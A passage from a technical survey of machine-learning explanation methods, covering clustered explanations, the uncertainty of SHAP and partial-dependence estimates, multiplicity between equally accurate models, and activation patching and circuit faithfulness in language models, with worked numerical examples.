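Their switching model, which uses X1 and X2 when X6 is negative and X3 and X4 otherwise, shows why this can work. When X6 is negative, leaving out X1 causes a squared error of X1², which averages 1/3, while leaving out X3 causes none. When X6 is positive, the reverse holds. The lists of scores therefore form two groups that match the two branches. A decision tree trained to predict the clusters first split at X6 = 0.

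Amoukou and Brunel's count of correct top-ranked features, given earlier for SHAP and LIME, also covers R-LOCO and two more models:

| Model | R-LOCO | R-LOCO, true groups given | LIME | SHAP | One ranking for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear branches | 97% | 100% | 53% | 41% | 50% |
| Two branches with curved terms | 86% | 100% | 43% | 30% | 50% |
| Branches containing products | 67% | 94% | 44% | 44% | 50% |

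The second column shows that most of R-LOCO's errors come from the clustering. If a cluster contains cases from another branch, the error in its scores grows in proportion to the share of those cases. The number of clusters mattered less. Accuracy on the first model stayed between 96% and 98% with 2 to 20 clusters.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage over SHAP, since by the earlier calculation exact SHAP values should reach about 80% on the first model. The test also suits a method based on groups, because it checks only which branch a case is in, not which of the two features in that branch matters more for that case.

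Using real data on diabetes and Californian house prices, Amoukou and Brunel set each method's top features to zero and measured how much the model's error rose. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data and, for the top three features, on the housing data. Again, the test is close to what R-LOCO estimates, because both measure prediction error against the true outcome, whereas SHAP explains the prediction.

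R-LOCO would not find the two groups in the four-input model. Leaving out X1 or X2 changes the prediction by 3·x1·x2, and the square of that, 9·x1², is the same whether X2 is +1 or −1. Amoukou and Brunel describe this failure for a similar function and suggest adding the signed change to the list of scores, but the signed change is 0.3 for both (0.1, 1, 1, 0.2) and (−0.1, −1, 1, 0.2), whose slopes for X1 have opposite signs. These two cases also have the same SHAP values, so clustering SHAP values cannot separate them either. GRANITE can, because it takes into account how each prediction changes as X1 varies.

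### Clustering heat maps

Averaging the explanations for a whole class of images often reveals little. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, note that the average heat map for ships highlights the centre of the picture, although the classifier may rely on the sails in one photograph and the bow in another. Their method, SpRAy, computes a heat map for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation and clusters the maps. A person then looks at examples from each cluster to work out what the classifier is using.

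They applied it to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The clusters showed four ways of recognising a horse:

- the horse and its rider
- a source tag, a line of text naming the picture's origin, in upright photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding
- the same kind of tag in wide photographs

About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. Removing it greatly weakened the classification, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The classifier's reliance on the tag was not apparent from its test accuracy. The number of clusters need not equal the number of strategies, since two of the clusters correspond to the same shortcut, probably because the tag appears in different positions in portrait and landscape pictures.

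Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag by looking at individual heat maps. The clustering also revealed that a second classifier, a neural network, recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make each picture square. They had missed this when inspecting the maps by hand. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

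Researchers still use this approach. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, provide programs that compute the heat maps, cluster them and display the results for a person to explore. Clustering cannot distinguish a legitimate strategy from a shortcut, so a person still has to examine the results.

### Recomputing explanations within a group

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging the scores of a group's members can give a wrong explanation for the group. Methods such as SHAP replace masked inputs with values from the whole dataset, so the model's behaviour outside the group affects the scores inside it. In the four-input model, the SHAP value of X1 among cases with X2 at +1 is 1.5·x1 when the whole dataset is the reference, but the full 3·x1 when only that group is.

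But the groups may need to change when the scores do, so CohEx updates both in turn. It starts with random groups, recomputes each case's explanation using only its own group, and then regroups the cases so that those in each group are close together in the feature space and have similar explanations. It repeats the last two steps until the fit stops improving, then restarts from other random groups and keeps the best result.

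Meng and colleagues tested whether an explanation was specific to its group by randomly changing the model's output outside the group and measuring how much the explanation changed. On bike-rental data, CohEx scored 0.50, while three methods that do not recompute scored between 2.5 and 3.6 (lower is better).

Meng and colleagues ran each method several times on the same data and compared the groups using an index that is 100% for identical groupings and about 0% for chance agreement. CohEx's groups were unstable, scoring between 33% and 44% on three datasets, so a customer could change groups from one run to the next with no change in the model or the data. REPID, which builds a tree as GRANITE does, scored 100% on two of the datasets and 47% on the third. The low score is probably due to the random copies that LIME generates, since only that test used LIME. A score of 100% shows that the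 tree is reproducible on the same data, but the tests did not measure whether new data would move its boundaries.

### Choosing a few explanations that fit many cases

Another approach starts with local explanations that can make predictions, such as LIME's linear models, and looks for a few that also work for other cases. In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) test each explanation on every case. An explanation covers a case if its prediction is within a chosen error of the model's. One version of their algorithm repeatedly adds the explanation that covers the most cases not yet covered. The resulting set is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many cases as the best possible set of the same size. Other versions minimise the average error or balance error against coverage.

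On many of the datasets tested, five explanations predicted the model's output about as well as a full set of 500. A small set can even predict better on new cases, because each new case gets the explanation of the most similar training case, and an explanation fitted to one training case may not suit its neighbours. On the Adult income data, however, a single linear model for all cases predicted the classifier's output on new cases better than the full sets of local explanations did, although it covered only about 60% of the cases.

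Covering a case is also not the same as explaining it. In the four-input model, take the case (0.1, −1, 1, 0.2) and use its gradient to build a linear explanation:

−3·x1 + 0.3·x2 + x3 + 2·x4 + 0.3

For x = (0.1, 1, 1, 0.2) this gives −0.3 + 0.3 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.7, exactly the model's prediction. So the explanation covers x, but it implies that raising X1 would lower the prediction, when it would raise it. An analyst can reduce this risk by checking the explanation on several altered copies of the case as well as the case itself.

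Seppäläinen and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm ignores where cases lie in the feature space. Cases that share an explanation may have no simple description in common, so a user may learn that explanation 3 applies to a case without learning why.

### Groups chosen in advance

Categories that people already understand avoid this problem. In *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) study a classifier that decides whether a person or a language model wrote a customer's messages. They group pieces of text by dialogue act, which is what the customer is doing with the words, such as stating the number of travellers. For each act, they average the score of each word or phrase over the training data and list the ones that most strongly suggest a human or a machine. To explain a new message, their program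 combines the lists for the acts in that message.

When customers described their travel needs, for example, phrases such as "any recommendations?" pointed to a machine and "my wife" to a human. Yuan and colleagues compared these group lists with a single list for the whole dataset by measuring how strongly up to 20 top entries affected the classification of individual messages. The group lists had a larger effect for both datasets, both classes and both averaging methods.

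Part of the advantage may be that a list for the right dialogue act contains more words that occur in the message, since absent words cannot affect the classification. Such a list is still useful to someone reading about one message. Yuan and colleagues also surveyed 13 people, who preferred the full report to a plain list of scores in 69% of their responses. But the full report explained the scores in sentences, so the survey does not show whether the grouping helped.

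### Small groups and cases that fit none

Dividing the data leaves fewer cases for each explanation. Herbinger and colleagues applied GRANITE to data on 442 diabetes patients, holding out 88 for testing. Over all patients, body measurements and blood tests were the most important groups of features, but among people with a low body mass index, blood tests were by far the most important. Further splits on blood pressure and sex gave four regions. If these were equally large, each would contain only 22 test patients, and an average over 22 cases has about twice the sampling error of an average over 88. The ranking may also have changed partly because body mass index varies less within each region, as with age in the insurance data.

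Some cases may not belong in any group. If the slope of X1 in the four-input model had the opposite sign for one case in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one such case, but GRANITE's default settings require at least 20 cases in a region. The unusual case would therefore share a region with ordinary ones and receive an explanation with the wrong sign for X1.

R-LOCO has a category for "undecidable" cases, but it covers only those exactly equally close to more than one cluster, so a case far from every cluster still gets the scores of the nearest. ExplainReduce is better at exposing possible outliers, because none of its chosen explanations predicts them well. For a tree such as GRANITE's, the analyst can compare the case's own ICE curves with the average curves of its region. This takes a few dozen model runs per feature and would reveal the reversed slope.

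## How certain an explanation is

An analyst who explains the same prediction twice may get two different sets of scores. Some of the difference is error, which more computation or data would reduce. The rest comes from choices about what to explain, so more data would not remove it.

| Source of variation | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling inside the method | Run the method again on the same model and case | More samples |
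| A finite dataset | Repeat the calculation on resampled cases | More cases |
| Training | Train the model again and explain the new one | Usually more training data |
| The reference distribution | Use another reference population | Nothing, because it is part of the question |
| Settings, such as how features are encoded | Change the setting | Nothing, for the same reason |

### What more data does

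In the four-input model, f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, the SHAP values of X1 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Their average over n randomly chosen cases has a standard error, or typical distance from 0, of 1.5/√n.

| Cases | Standard error | 95% interval for the average | Cases whose own value lies within that distance of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | ±0.29 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | ±0.029 | 1.6% |
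| 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | ±0.0029 | 0.16% |

A hundred times more data makes the average ten times more precise, but the standard deviation of the SHAP values stays at 1.5. With a million cases, the analyst knows the average to within 0.003, yet fewer than one case in 600 has a SHAP value that close to it. A narrow interval around an average is therefore no evidence that the average describes individual cases, and a report that gives the standard error should also give the standard deviation.

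The square-root rule also applies to averages over altered copies of one input, as in SmoothGrad. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, prove this for layer-wise relevance propagation and calculate how many copies are enough. In the version that passes back only positive contributions, a pixel's score is a share between 0 and 1. By their formula, 738 copies bring one pixel's average within 0.05 of its long-run value with 95% probability, however large the network's weights are. For gradients, the number depends on the weights. An error of 0.05 is still large for a single pixel, because the average share in an image with 50,000 pixels is only 0.00002.

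### Sampling inside SHAP

SHAP software often draws its masked values from a small random sample of the dataset, called the background. The background commonly has 100 cases. For the case x = (0.1, 1, 1, 0.2), the SHAP value of X4 is then 2 × (0.2 − the background's average of X4). That average varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the SHAP value is 0.4 give or take 0.2.

The score for X1 is less reliable. It should be 0.15, but the background's averages of X1 and of X1·X2 are not exactly zero, and each adds an error of 1.5 times its size. Together, these errors give the score a standard deviation of 0.21, so the score is negative in about a quarter of runs. With a background of 10,000 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.02.

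Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this effect on real data. They ran SHAP five times on the same trained model, with backgrounds of 100 cases. With a neural network designed for tables, the most important feature differed between runs for 8% of applicants in the German Credit dataset, 11% of patients in a diabetes dataset, and 68% of the 45,000 borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit dataset.

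On the last dataset, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 cases reduced how often two runs produced different sets of top three features from 49% to 19%. The scores changed little between runs, but many were nearly equal, so small errors were enough to reorder the features. Listing the scores with their ranges would show these near-ties, which a ranking hides.

A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. The network gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet no two of the five runs produced the same top three features, and the applicant's credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features each reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

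Scores can be stable and still be wrong. If an analyst replaces the random background with the centres of 100 clusters, repeated runs agree much more closely, but the centres describe a different reference population. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the cluster centres gave a different top three features from the full background in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random backgrounds.

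### Confidence intervals for model-level explanations

Each point on a partial dependence curve is an average of predictions, and permutation importance is an average of increases in error. If the model is fixed, the analyst can compute a confidence interval for either from the spread of the numbers being averaged. For example, the predictions averaged at X1 = 1 in the four-input model have a standard deviation of √14, or about 3.7. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.74 on either side of the average.

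This interval describes one trained model. As the number of test cases grows, its width shrinks towards zero, even if a different training sample would have produced a clearly different curve. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, therefore include the variation from retraining:

1. Draw a random part of the data for training and keep the rest for testing.
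2. Train a model and compute its curve or importance score on the test part.
3. Repeat this about 15 times with new random splits, and average the results.
4. Estimate the variance of that average as

(1/m + n_test/n_train) · s²

Here m is the number of models, s² is the variance of the results between models, and n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. The usual formula for the variance of an average, s²/m, assumes independent results. But these models share much of their training data, so they resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. With 15 models and 63% of the data used for training, the extra term makes the interval about three times as wide.

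To test the intervals, the researchers simulated data 10,000 times and counted how often a 95% interval contained the average result for models trained on fresh data. These are the figures for a linear relationship and 1,000 cases, with training sets drawn with replacement:

| Model | Partial dependence, s²/m | Partial dependence, corrected | Permutation importance, s²/m | Permutation importance, corrected |
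|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 41% | 89% | 25% | 68% |
| Random forest | 38% | 87% | 42% | 90% |
| Decision tree | 57% | 96% | 42% | 90% |

The correction is rough, and most of the corrected intervals are still too narrow. Training more than about 20 models makes them even narrower and less likely to contain the right value, because retraining on the same data adds no new information.

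Ignoring the other source of error, which comes from averaging over a limited number of cases, is also a mistake. In another simulation, 95% intervals for partial dependence contained the true value only about 35% of the time because they ignored this error and used only the standard formula for the uncertainty of a linear regression fit.

The right interval depends on the conclusion being drawn. An auditor describing the model a bank uses needs only the interval for a fixed model. A researcher studying a disease needs an interval based on retrained models, since the conclusion shouldn't depend on which patients happened to be in the training set. Molnar and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest that predicts heart disease, trained on 60% of a dataset of 918 people. In the single model, cholesterol was among the most important features. Averaged over 15 models, sex and a measurement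 from an exercise test ranked above it. Only two features, the type of chest pain and the slope of part of the heart trace, had intervals that excluded zero. A bump in the age curve at around 50 also became smoother, so the researchers attribute part of it to chance in training.

Even these intervals do not account for systematic error. If the true relationship is curved and every model is a straight line, all the models will give nearly the same wrong answer.

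Missing data add further uncertainty. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, deleted values from simulated data, filled the gaps in several ways and computed intervals for partial dependence, permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP values. Filling each gap once and treating the filled-in values as real data made the intervals too narrow. With boosted trees and gaps filled with the feature's mean, the interval for permutation importance shrank as more data went missing. Multiple imputation fills the gaps 10 to 40 times with different plausible values, trains models on every version and adds the variation between versions to the interval. Its intervals usually came closer to containing the true value 95% of the time, as intended.

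They also deleted 40% of the values in a dataset of 1,599 red wines. Filling the gaps with means raised the model's squared error only from 0.41 to 0.48, but it drastically reduced the apparent importance of alcohol, the most important feature. An explanation can therefore become unreliable even when the model remains reasonably accurate.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

If the data for the four-input model had another column, Z, that always equaled X4, one training run might learn the term 2·X4, a second 2·Z and a third X4 + Z. All three models would make the same predictions for every real case. But with marginal masking, the SHAP value of X4 for x would be 0.4 in the first model, 0 in the second and 0.2 in the third.

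A Rashomon set is a set of models with nearly the best achievable accuracy. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reviews studies in which such models often gave conflicting attributions. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021), models of similar accuracy on the German Credit dataset agreed, on average, on fewer than two of the five features that most influenced a decision. The paper also proves that two deep networks can agree on the label of every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere.

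Averaging over a dataset does not remove this variation. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 models to predict credit card default and ranked each model's features by total absolute SHAP value. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. One feature describing repayment status had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The variation was greatest for features in the middle of the ranking, so a statement about the top feature was much more reliable than one about the twentieth.

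Whether retraining or sampling matters more depends on the data and the method. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed SHAP explanations more on their two small datasets, which have fewer than 1,000 cases each, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two datasets with about 45,000. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) used a different explanation method on data from online courses. Retraining with different random seeds produced five networks whose importance scores varied considerably, while scores from five runs of the method on one network varied much less.

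How much an explanation varies between training runs also depends on what changes between them. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that changing a network's random starting weights tended to alter attribution maps the most. Changing the order of the training examples typically produced more models with near-best accuracy, but these models tended to agree on individual predictions. The number of near-best models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree.

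If an applicant asks why a particular model rejected her, the answer can be correct despite this variation, because only one model made the decision. The variation does limit what the answer shows about credit risk. In the example with Z, "X4 raised your score" is true of the first model, but the data support it no better than "Z raised your score".

### How features are encoded

The explanation of a prediction can also change when the analyst represents a feature differently, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the analyst of the four-input model sorts X4 into two groups, negative and positive, and replaces each value with its group's median, −0.67 or +0.67. For x, X4 changes from 0.2 to 0.67. Its SHAP value rises from 0.4 to 1.35, which is now higher than X3's unchanged value of 1.

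*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports similar changes in models trained on US census data. One model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. The researchers divided ages into 12 equally wide ranges and replaced each age with the median age in its range, without changing the model. The weight of age fell to 0.37, and age became the fifth most important feature.

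A larger set of experiments used a newly trained model for each encoding. The rank of age changed by up to 20 places for some people, and where age had been the top feature, it often fell three to five places. These figures combine the effects of encoding and retraining. Some of the change is legitimate, because a model given only broad age ranges has less information about age.

The experiments with a fixed model are more troubling, because a company could use the same methods to hide its reliance on a protected feature. Age ranges that an automated search chose to make age look unimportant mostly did so better than equally wide ranges. In a model of public health insurance coverage, simply putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

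The researchers checked whether the altered scores still added up to the original yes-or-no prediction. The scores did so for at least 88% of people when the researchers altered age, and 98% when they altered race. The test is lenient because it checks only the yes-or-no prediction. In the four-input example, the altered scores sum to 2.65 although the model's prediction is 1.7, and they still pass if any positive output counts as a yes. An auditor who compared the sum with the actual output would see that the scores explain a different input.

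### Sensitivity analysis of the explanation itself

An explanation method is itself a function of the model, the settings and the data, so Scholbeck and colleagues suggest applying sensitivity analysis to it. For example, an analyst could vary the cases used to compute a partial dependence curve, or the neighbourhood width in LIME.

For example, the score of X1 at x depends on which cases the analyst uses as the reference population and how much of the interaction they include in the score.

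| Reference population | No interaction | Half (SHAP) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Cases with X2 = +1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the six combinations are equally likely, the score has a variance of about 0.013. The Sobol' indices attribute 3/7 of this variance to the reference population alone, 2/7 to the treatment of interactions alone and 2/7 to the two settings jointly. The joint part arises because the treatment of interactions matters only when all cases serve as the reference. The scores of X3 and X4 are 1 and 0.4 in all six combinations, so an analyst can report them without qualification. For X1, the analyst should report the range and the settings that produce it.

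Averaging the six scores, which gives 0.225, does not resolve the differences between settings, because each score is the correct answer to a different question rather than a noisy estimate of the same quantity.

Hwang and colleagues' comparison of retraining and rerunning is in effect a simple sensitivity analysis with the random seeds as inputs. They varied the training seed with the explanation settings fixed, then the background seed with the model fixed. Because this design changes one input at a time, it cannot detect an interaction, such as a background sample that matters only for some of the trained models. Testing every combination of five models and five backgrounds would take 25 runs, and one run on the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

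### Attributing a prediction's uncertainty

Some models produce an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. A Gaussian process, for example, returns a normal distribution for each case instead of a single number. One version is built as a sum of main effects and interactions, each averaging zero, so the analyst doesn't have to decompose the model afterwards.

Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, show how to compute exact Shapley values for such models. As before, each feature receives an equal share of every term it belongs to. But the terms are now uncertain, so the score is uncertain too, with variance

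Var(φᵢ) = Σ Σ Cov(f_S, f_T) / (|S|·|T|)

where both sums run over all sets of features that contain i. The covariances are needed because the model estimates all its terms from the same data, so their errors can be related.

Suppose a Gaussian process has learned the four-input model. At x, it estimates the interaction as 0.3 (standard deviation 0.4), the X3 term as 1 (standard deviation 0.2) and the X4 term as 0.4 (standard deviation 0.1), with independent errors. X1 receives half of the interaction, so its score is 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the true value could be positive or negative.

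Because the scores add up to the prediction, their variances and covariances add up to its variance, which is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.21. The interaction causes 0.16 of that, so X1 and X2 together account for 76% of the uncertainty in this prediction but only 18% of its value. Someone who wants a more reliable prediction for x should collect data on how X1 and X2 interact, even though X3 is the main reason the prediction is high.

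The second calculation by Mohammadi and colleagues covers the whole model. It takes the variance of the output across the population and divides it among the features, as Shapley effects do. This variance measures how much predictions differ between cases, not how uncertain any single prediction is.

A recursion avoids going through every possible term, and the computation it needs grows only with the square of the number of features. It doesn't sample feature sets, which removes one source of error. Others remain, because the decomposition treats the features as independent, and the stated uncertainty is only as good as the model's assumptions about how smooth the true function is and how noisy the data are.

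## Sensitivity of a language model to its internal components

A neural network computes its output in steps, which produce intermediate values called activations. Someone with access to the network's internals can change an activation instead of an input to measure how sensitive the output is to one part of the network. Researchers do this mostly with language models, which give every possible next word in a text a score, called a logit. Most language models consist of layers with two kinds of components. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks process the information at each position.

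### Activation patching

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe how to measure the effect of one component on one prompt:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations.
2. Run it on a contrasting prompt, "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the contrasting prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one.

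The usual measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose it is 4 in the first run, −2 in the second and 1 in the third. Replacing the activation restored 3 of the 6 points lost, so the component scores 0.5. Researchers also copy the activation in the other direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, to test whether the correct answer depends on the component.

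Patching applies masking inside the network, using a component's activation on another prompt as the baseline. Like occlusion, it credits a component with the full effect of its interactions with other components. It can also miss a component that matters, because if two heads do the same job, replacing the activation of one may not change the output.

The scores depend on how the analyst makes the contrasting prompt. Some researchers add random noise to the model's representation of the landmark's name instead of swapping the landmark. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the peak effect of the MLP blocks two to five times as large as swapping did. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping because they suspect that noise produces activations that never occur in normal use.

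### The gradient approximation

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without running it:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the component's activation in the run to be altered, a′ is the activation that would replace it, and M is the output measure. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components.

| | One pair of prompts, k components | 1,000 pairs, 1,000 components |
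|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | k + 2 runs | About 1 million runs |
| Attribution patching | 2 runs and 1 backward pass | 2,000 runs and 1,000 backward passes |

The saving in computation is essential for small units because there are so many of them. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). They screen units with attribution patching, then check the highest-ranked ones with exact patches.

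The estimate is poor if the output curves between a and a′. For example, a network could compute the term 3·X1·X2 of the four-input model from two units, u = X1 + X2 and v = X1 − X2, as 0.75·(u² − v²). Suppose an analyst patches each unit at x = (0.1, 1, 1, 0.2) with its value from the same case with X2 at −1:

| Unit | Value at x | Value copied in | Exact effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
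| u | 1.1 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −3.3 |
| v | −0.9 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 2.7 |

The estimates are far too large, and one has the wrong sign. Adding half the second derivative times the squared change in activation corrects both exactly, because the curvature here is constant. Zhang and Wang (2026) apply this correction to language models in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. A version that divides the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. They trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Correcting only for the curvature at the component itself was worse than not correcting at all.

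Averaging over prompts does not remove such errors. If the analyst switches X2 in every case of the population, the estimate for u is too low by 3 each time, so it averages −3 although the exact effects average 0. But one exact patch would reveal the error of 3, and the analyst could then correct every other estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that a component's error also tends to recur across prompts in language models. Corrections learned from separate prompts cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on a fact-completion task.

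### From scores to a circuit

A circuit is a small set of components, and often of the connections between them, that researchers say performs a task. To find one automatically, researchers collect many prompts for the task, score every connection on each prompt, average the scores and keep the connections with the largest averages. Some searches average the signed scores, so a connection's positive and negative scores can cancel out. Others, including the one in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), average absolute values.

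To test a circuit, researchers replace all activations outside it and compare the output with the full model's. This comparison measures the circuit's faithfulness, often as the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit reproduces.

The best-known circuit performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Researchers identified it largely by hand. According to the published explanation, the circuit finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. On average, it reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names.

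### Published circuits, prompt by prompt

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) scored this circuit on individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and on a few prompts the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores were consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

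An average can hide such differences. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3.5 and 0.6. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 100%, although the circuit is off by 0.5 on both prompts. Computing the ratio for each prompt separately gives 88% and 600%.

The 600% comes from dividing by a number close to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this is also the usual cause of extreme scores in real circuits. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on the prompts with the worst scores. They therefore consider this variation mostly harmless.

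However, some failures do not depend on division. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, measured the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's probabilities for the next word, which is 0 if they are identical. For each of three published circuits, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations:

| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
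|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next parameter in Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a year with a later one | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the worst pair, Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit predicts "them". The replacement activations came from a sentence in which Daniel gives a drink after Samuel and Adam go to a garden, where "them" would make sense. So information from the replacement prompt probably reached the output through parts outside the circuit.

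Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suspected that other components become active in romantic contexts. The ten pairs are weak evidence for this, because four of those six use the same sentence and the remaining four of the ten involve a basketball.

The choice of replacement affects the whole distribution of scores. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit scored lower when the replacements were activations from another prompt than when they were average activations. Replacing individual connections instead of whole components raised the scores, in one version to a median well above 100%.

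The choice of replacement can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues describe a tiny model that computes the proportion of x's in a text. One connection carries information about position that the model needs but that is the same for every text. Replacing the activation with zeros destroys this information, so the connection must be in the circuit. Replacing it with the activation from another text preserves the information, so the connection can be left out. An analyst therefore has to decide whether working out the position is part of the task.

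A high score also does not confirm the explanation of how a circuit works. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the indirect-object circuit on prompts that its published algorithm should fail to solve. The circuit still did well on them, and did better than the full model.

### Circuits that hold across prompts

Averaging can also merge different mechanisms into one circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and one found on the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition.

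They then looked for the same problem within single tasks by varying the wording, complexity or subject matter. Across four tasks and three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every indirect-object prompt that a model answered correctly. None of the three models used the same circuit for every prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two families according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they depended more on the surrounding wording, and in Gemma 2 2B neither factor separated them clearly. The researchers represent each family by its most typical circuit, the one with the smallest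 average distance from the others.

Circuits that look different can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model copies a word from earlier in the text, using common words in some prompts and rare ones in others. They extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits for common and rare words contained different connections, but generally worked on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by the circuits for most word groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with words of similar frequency gave different circuits.

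Overlap in connections alone is therefore poor evidence about mechanisms. The transfer failures that Rai and colleagues found are stronger evidence because they show that a circuit stopped working. The two studies also varied different things, and a model may treat rare and common words alike but respond differently to a new sentence structure.

Rai and colleagues propose clustering prompts by their connection scores before looking for circuits. In the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, the clustering mostly separated the two variants. In the other pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

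Whether a circuit recurs also depends on the size of its parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits of whole components with circuits of individual MLP neurons, across six tasks and five models. They measured how much of each prompt's circuit consisted of parts found in at least half of the prompts for that task. They also disabled the recurring parts and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from disabling other tasks' circuits. One of their two scoring methods gave these results:

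| Parts of the circuit | Share that recurs (median) | Extra accuracy lost on the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of whole components recur because they consist mostly of parts that every task needs. Disabling the circuit for addition reduces performance on an unrelated task about as much as disabling that task's own circuit. Circuits of individual neurons are specific to a task, but most of their neurons change from prompt to prompt.

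### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is an instance-level explanation because it describes a single prompt rather than a whole task. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the method in 2025. A second network, trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks, expresses their activity as features, few of which are active on any one prompt. The graph's nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt and the possible outputs. Its connections show how strongly one node affects another. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) states that the graphs reveal the model's steps only "partially".

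According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, the largest version of the imitation predicted the same next word as the original model on only 50% of prompts. For each graph, the method adds error terms that make the output match the original model's exactly. These terms are also nodes, but nobody knows what they represent, so an analyst cannot match them between graphs.

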